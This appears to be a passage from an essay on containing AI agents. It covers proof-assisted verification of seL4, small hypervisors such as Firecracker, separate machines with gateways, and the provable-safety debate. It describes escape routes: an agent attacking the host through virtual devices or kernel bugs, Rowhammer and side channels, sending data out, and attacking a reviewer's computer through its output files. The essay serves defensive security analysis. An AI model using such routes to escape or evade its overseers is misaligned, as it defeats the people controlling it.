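Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that developers rarely prove software correct because, for most systems, the bugs are expected to cost less than the proof. AI makes proofs cheaper to write, and it makes bugs more expensive by helping attackers find them.

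The best measurements for kernels come from *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system uses a language model to propose the next step of a proof, then runs that step in Isabelle, the program used for the seL4 and Morello proofs. It discards results for which it finds a counterexample and continues from the most promising of the others. If the search fails, an automatic prover tries to complete the proof.

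The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set from seL4. An earlier attempt with fine-tuned models had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%. Experts who worked with the new system spent on average 79.8% less effort writing proofs. It used small language models, so the largest ones may well do better.

Writing proofs is only part of the work, because somebody also has to write the specification. He and colleagues estimate that the whole seL4 project took about 20 person-years. If half of that went into writing proofs, a split invented here for illustration, cutting that half by 79.8% would leave a total of about 12 person-years, or about 40% less.

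Using an unreliable model to write proofs is fairly safe, because Isabelle rejects any step that doesn't follow. Using one to write the specification is riskier, because if the specification permits something dangerous, a program that does it can still be proved correct.

### Smaller monitors

Code running in a virtual machine can attack the monitor through the virtual devices. Each device is code on the host that handles requests from the virtual machine, and a general-purpose monitor may emulate many devices, including old ones that few people use. Firecracker provides only a few, so an agent can reach less of the host's code. By Heiser's rule of thumb, removing 100,000 lines of reachable code would remove 100 to 300 bugs.

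The 2026 flaw in Firecracker was in an optional way of connecting virtual devices, so it posed no risk to users who had left that option off. But AWS warns that turning the option off can reduce throughput and increase delays.

A small monitor also relies on much larger software. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) explains that Firecracker uses KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. A companion program called the jailer adds a second barrier if someone escapes the microVM, but it also depends on that kernel. The notice describes a logic flaw in the jailer that could let an attacker overwrite files on the host, and neither Rust nor CHERI would prevent it.

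### Separate machines

An agent with its own physical machine shares no caches, memory chips or hypervisor with anyone else, so it can't use Rowhammer or most side channels against other users. If it takes over the kernel, it gains only what is on that machine. If the machine also has no network connection, the agent can't send data out or attack other systems over a network. Guillotine applies a similar separation of hardware within one computer.

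Few agents would be useful under those conditions. Even a coding agent's commands usually arrive over a network, and the agent also needs to install software and read documentation. An operator can copy approved packages to an internal server in advance, but the agent will sometimes need one that nobody copied. AISI left internet access on in its tests partly for this reason.

Dedicated hardware is expensive too. Giving a large server to one agent would waste most of the server's capacity. Smaller machines would waste less, but the operator would still have to restore each one, including its firmware, to a known state before reusing it.

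In practice, most separate networks have some connection to the outside. In 2020, on his blog microkerneldude, Heiser called physical separation "basically an illusion, except in some military settings". His example is a car with separate networks for entertainment and driving controls, where an attacker can go through some devices that connect to both. Artifactory was the same kind of connection at OpenAI.

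Physical separation therefore shifts much of the burden to the gateway. This can still be an improvement, because a gateway that only passes on approved requests can be far smaller than Linux, and so easier to write in Rust or prove correct. The agent's results also have to leave the machine. If a reviewer opens one of the agent's files in a program with a memory error, the agent could use that error to attack the reviewer's computer.

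### The case for provable safety

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that proof is the only way to guarantee that people can control highly capable AI, because no AI system, however intelligent, can do something mathematically impossible. They expected AI to find the difficult proofs, which much simpler programs would then check. They also wanted secure hardware that would check compliance with a formal specification before allowing an action.

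The usual objection is that proofs apply to models of machines, and a real machine may differ from its model. The seL4 Foundation accepts that a proof can fail if its assumptions about the physical world are wrong. seL4's developers completed their main proof five years before researchers described Rowhammer and nine years before Spectre became public. A proof can also be too narrow. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan argues that a whole system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves as proved.

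Configuration and people are further gaps. A verified kernel would not have corrected the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access.

Omohundro has replied that he wants formal models of the whole infrastructure, including hardware and the social processes that an AI might manipulate. Designers would then prove that adversaries of a specified class can't break specified safety rules, without having to prove that the AI itself will behave well. An untrusted AI could submit a design with a proof, and a trusted checker would accept the design only if the proof was valid. He concedes that an AI hiding outside this infrastructure could be a huge problem, and he thinks the risk is highest before such infrastructure exists.

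His reply works well for some configuration errors. seL4 has a tool that takes a written description of what each component may access and sets up the system to match, with a proof that it does. A similar tool could detect a network connection that contradicts the operator's rules, but not rules that are based on a misunderstanding.

It works less well for unknown physical effects and for people. In 2009, nobody could have included Rowhammer in a specified class of attacks, and no formal model can establish that a tired user will refuse a dangerous request.

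### Which alternatives still need the hardware

| Alternative | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Main cost | Where hardware memory safety still helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe language | No memory errors in safe code | Correct compiler and unsafe sections | Rewriting old code | Unsafe sections and remaining C |
| Verified kernel or component | Proved code follows its specification | Correct hardware, setup and specification | Years of expert work | Unproved code, and programs above the kernel |
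| Minimal monitor | None, but the agent can reach less code | A sound host kernel | Fewer features, sometimes lower speed | The host kernel and the monitor's unsafe sections |
| Separate machine | No memory or caches shared with others | A sound gateway | Expensive hardware and a less useful agent | The gateway, and computers that open the agent's files |

Formal verification can replace hardware memory safety in the code it covers. If seL4's assumptions hold, its verified kernel has no memory errors for CHERI's bounds checks to catch. Safe Rust can also prevent memory errors in new code, and a separate machine makes a kernel escape much less valuable. Like CHERI, all of these need a processor that works correctly.

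A minimal monitor depends most on the kernel beneath it, because an agent could escape through a memory error in any part of Linux it can still reach. Nobody is likely to rewrite all of Linux in a safe language or formally verify it soon. An operator who relies on Linux to confine agents can either protect its C code with hardware or move isolation to a smaller body of code, as AWS has begun to do.
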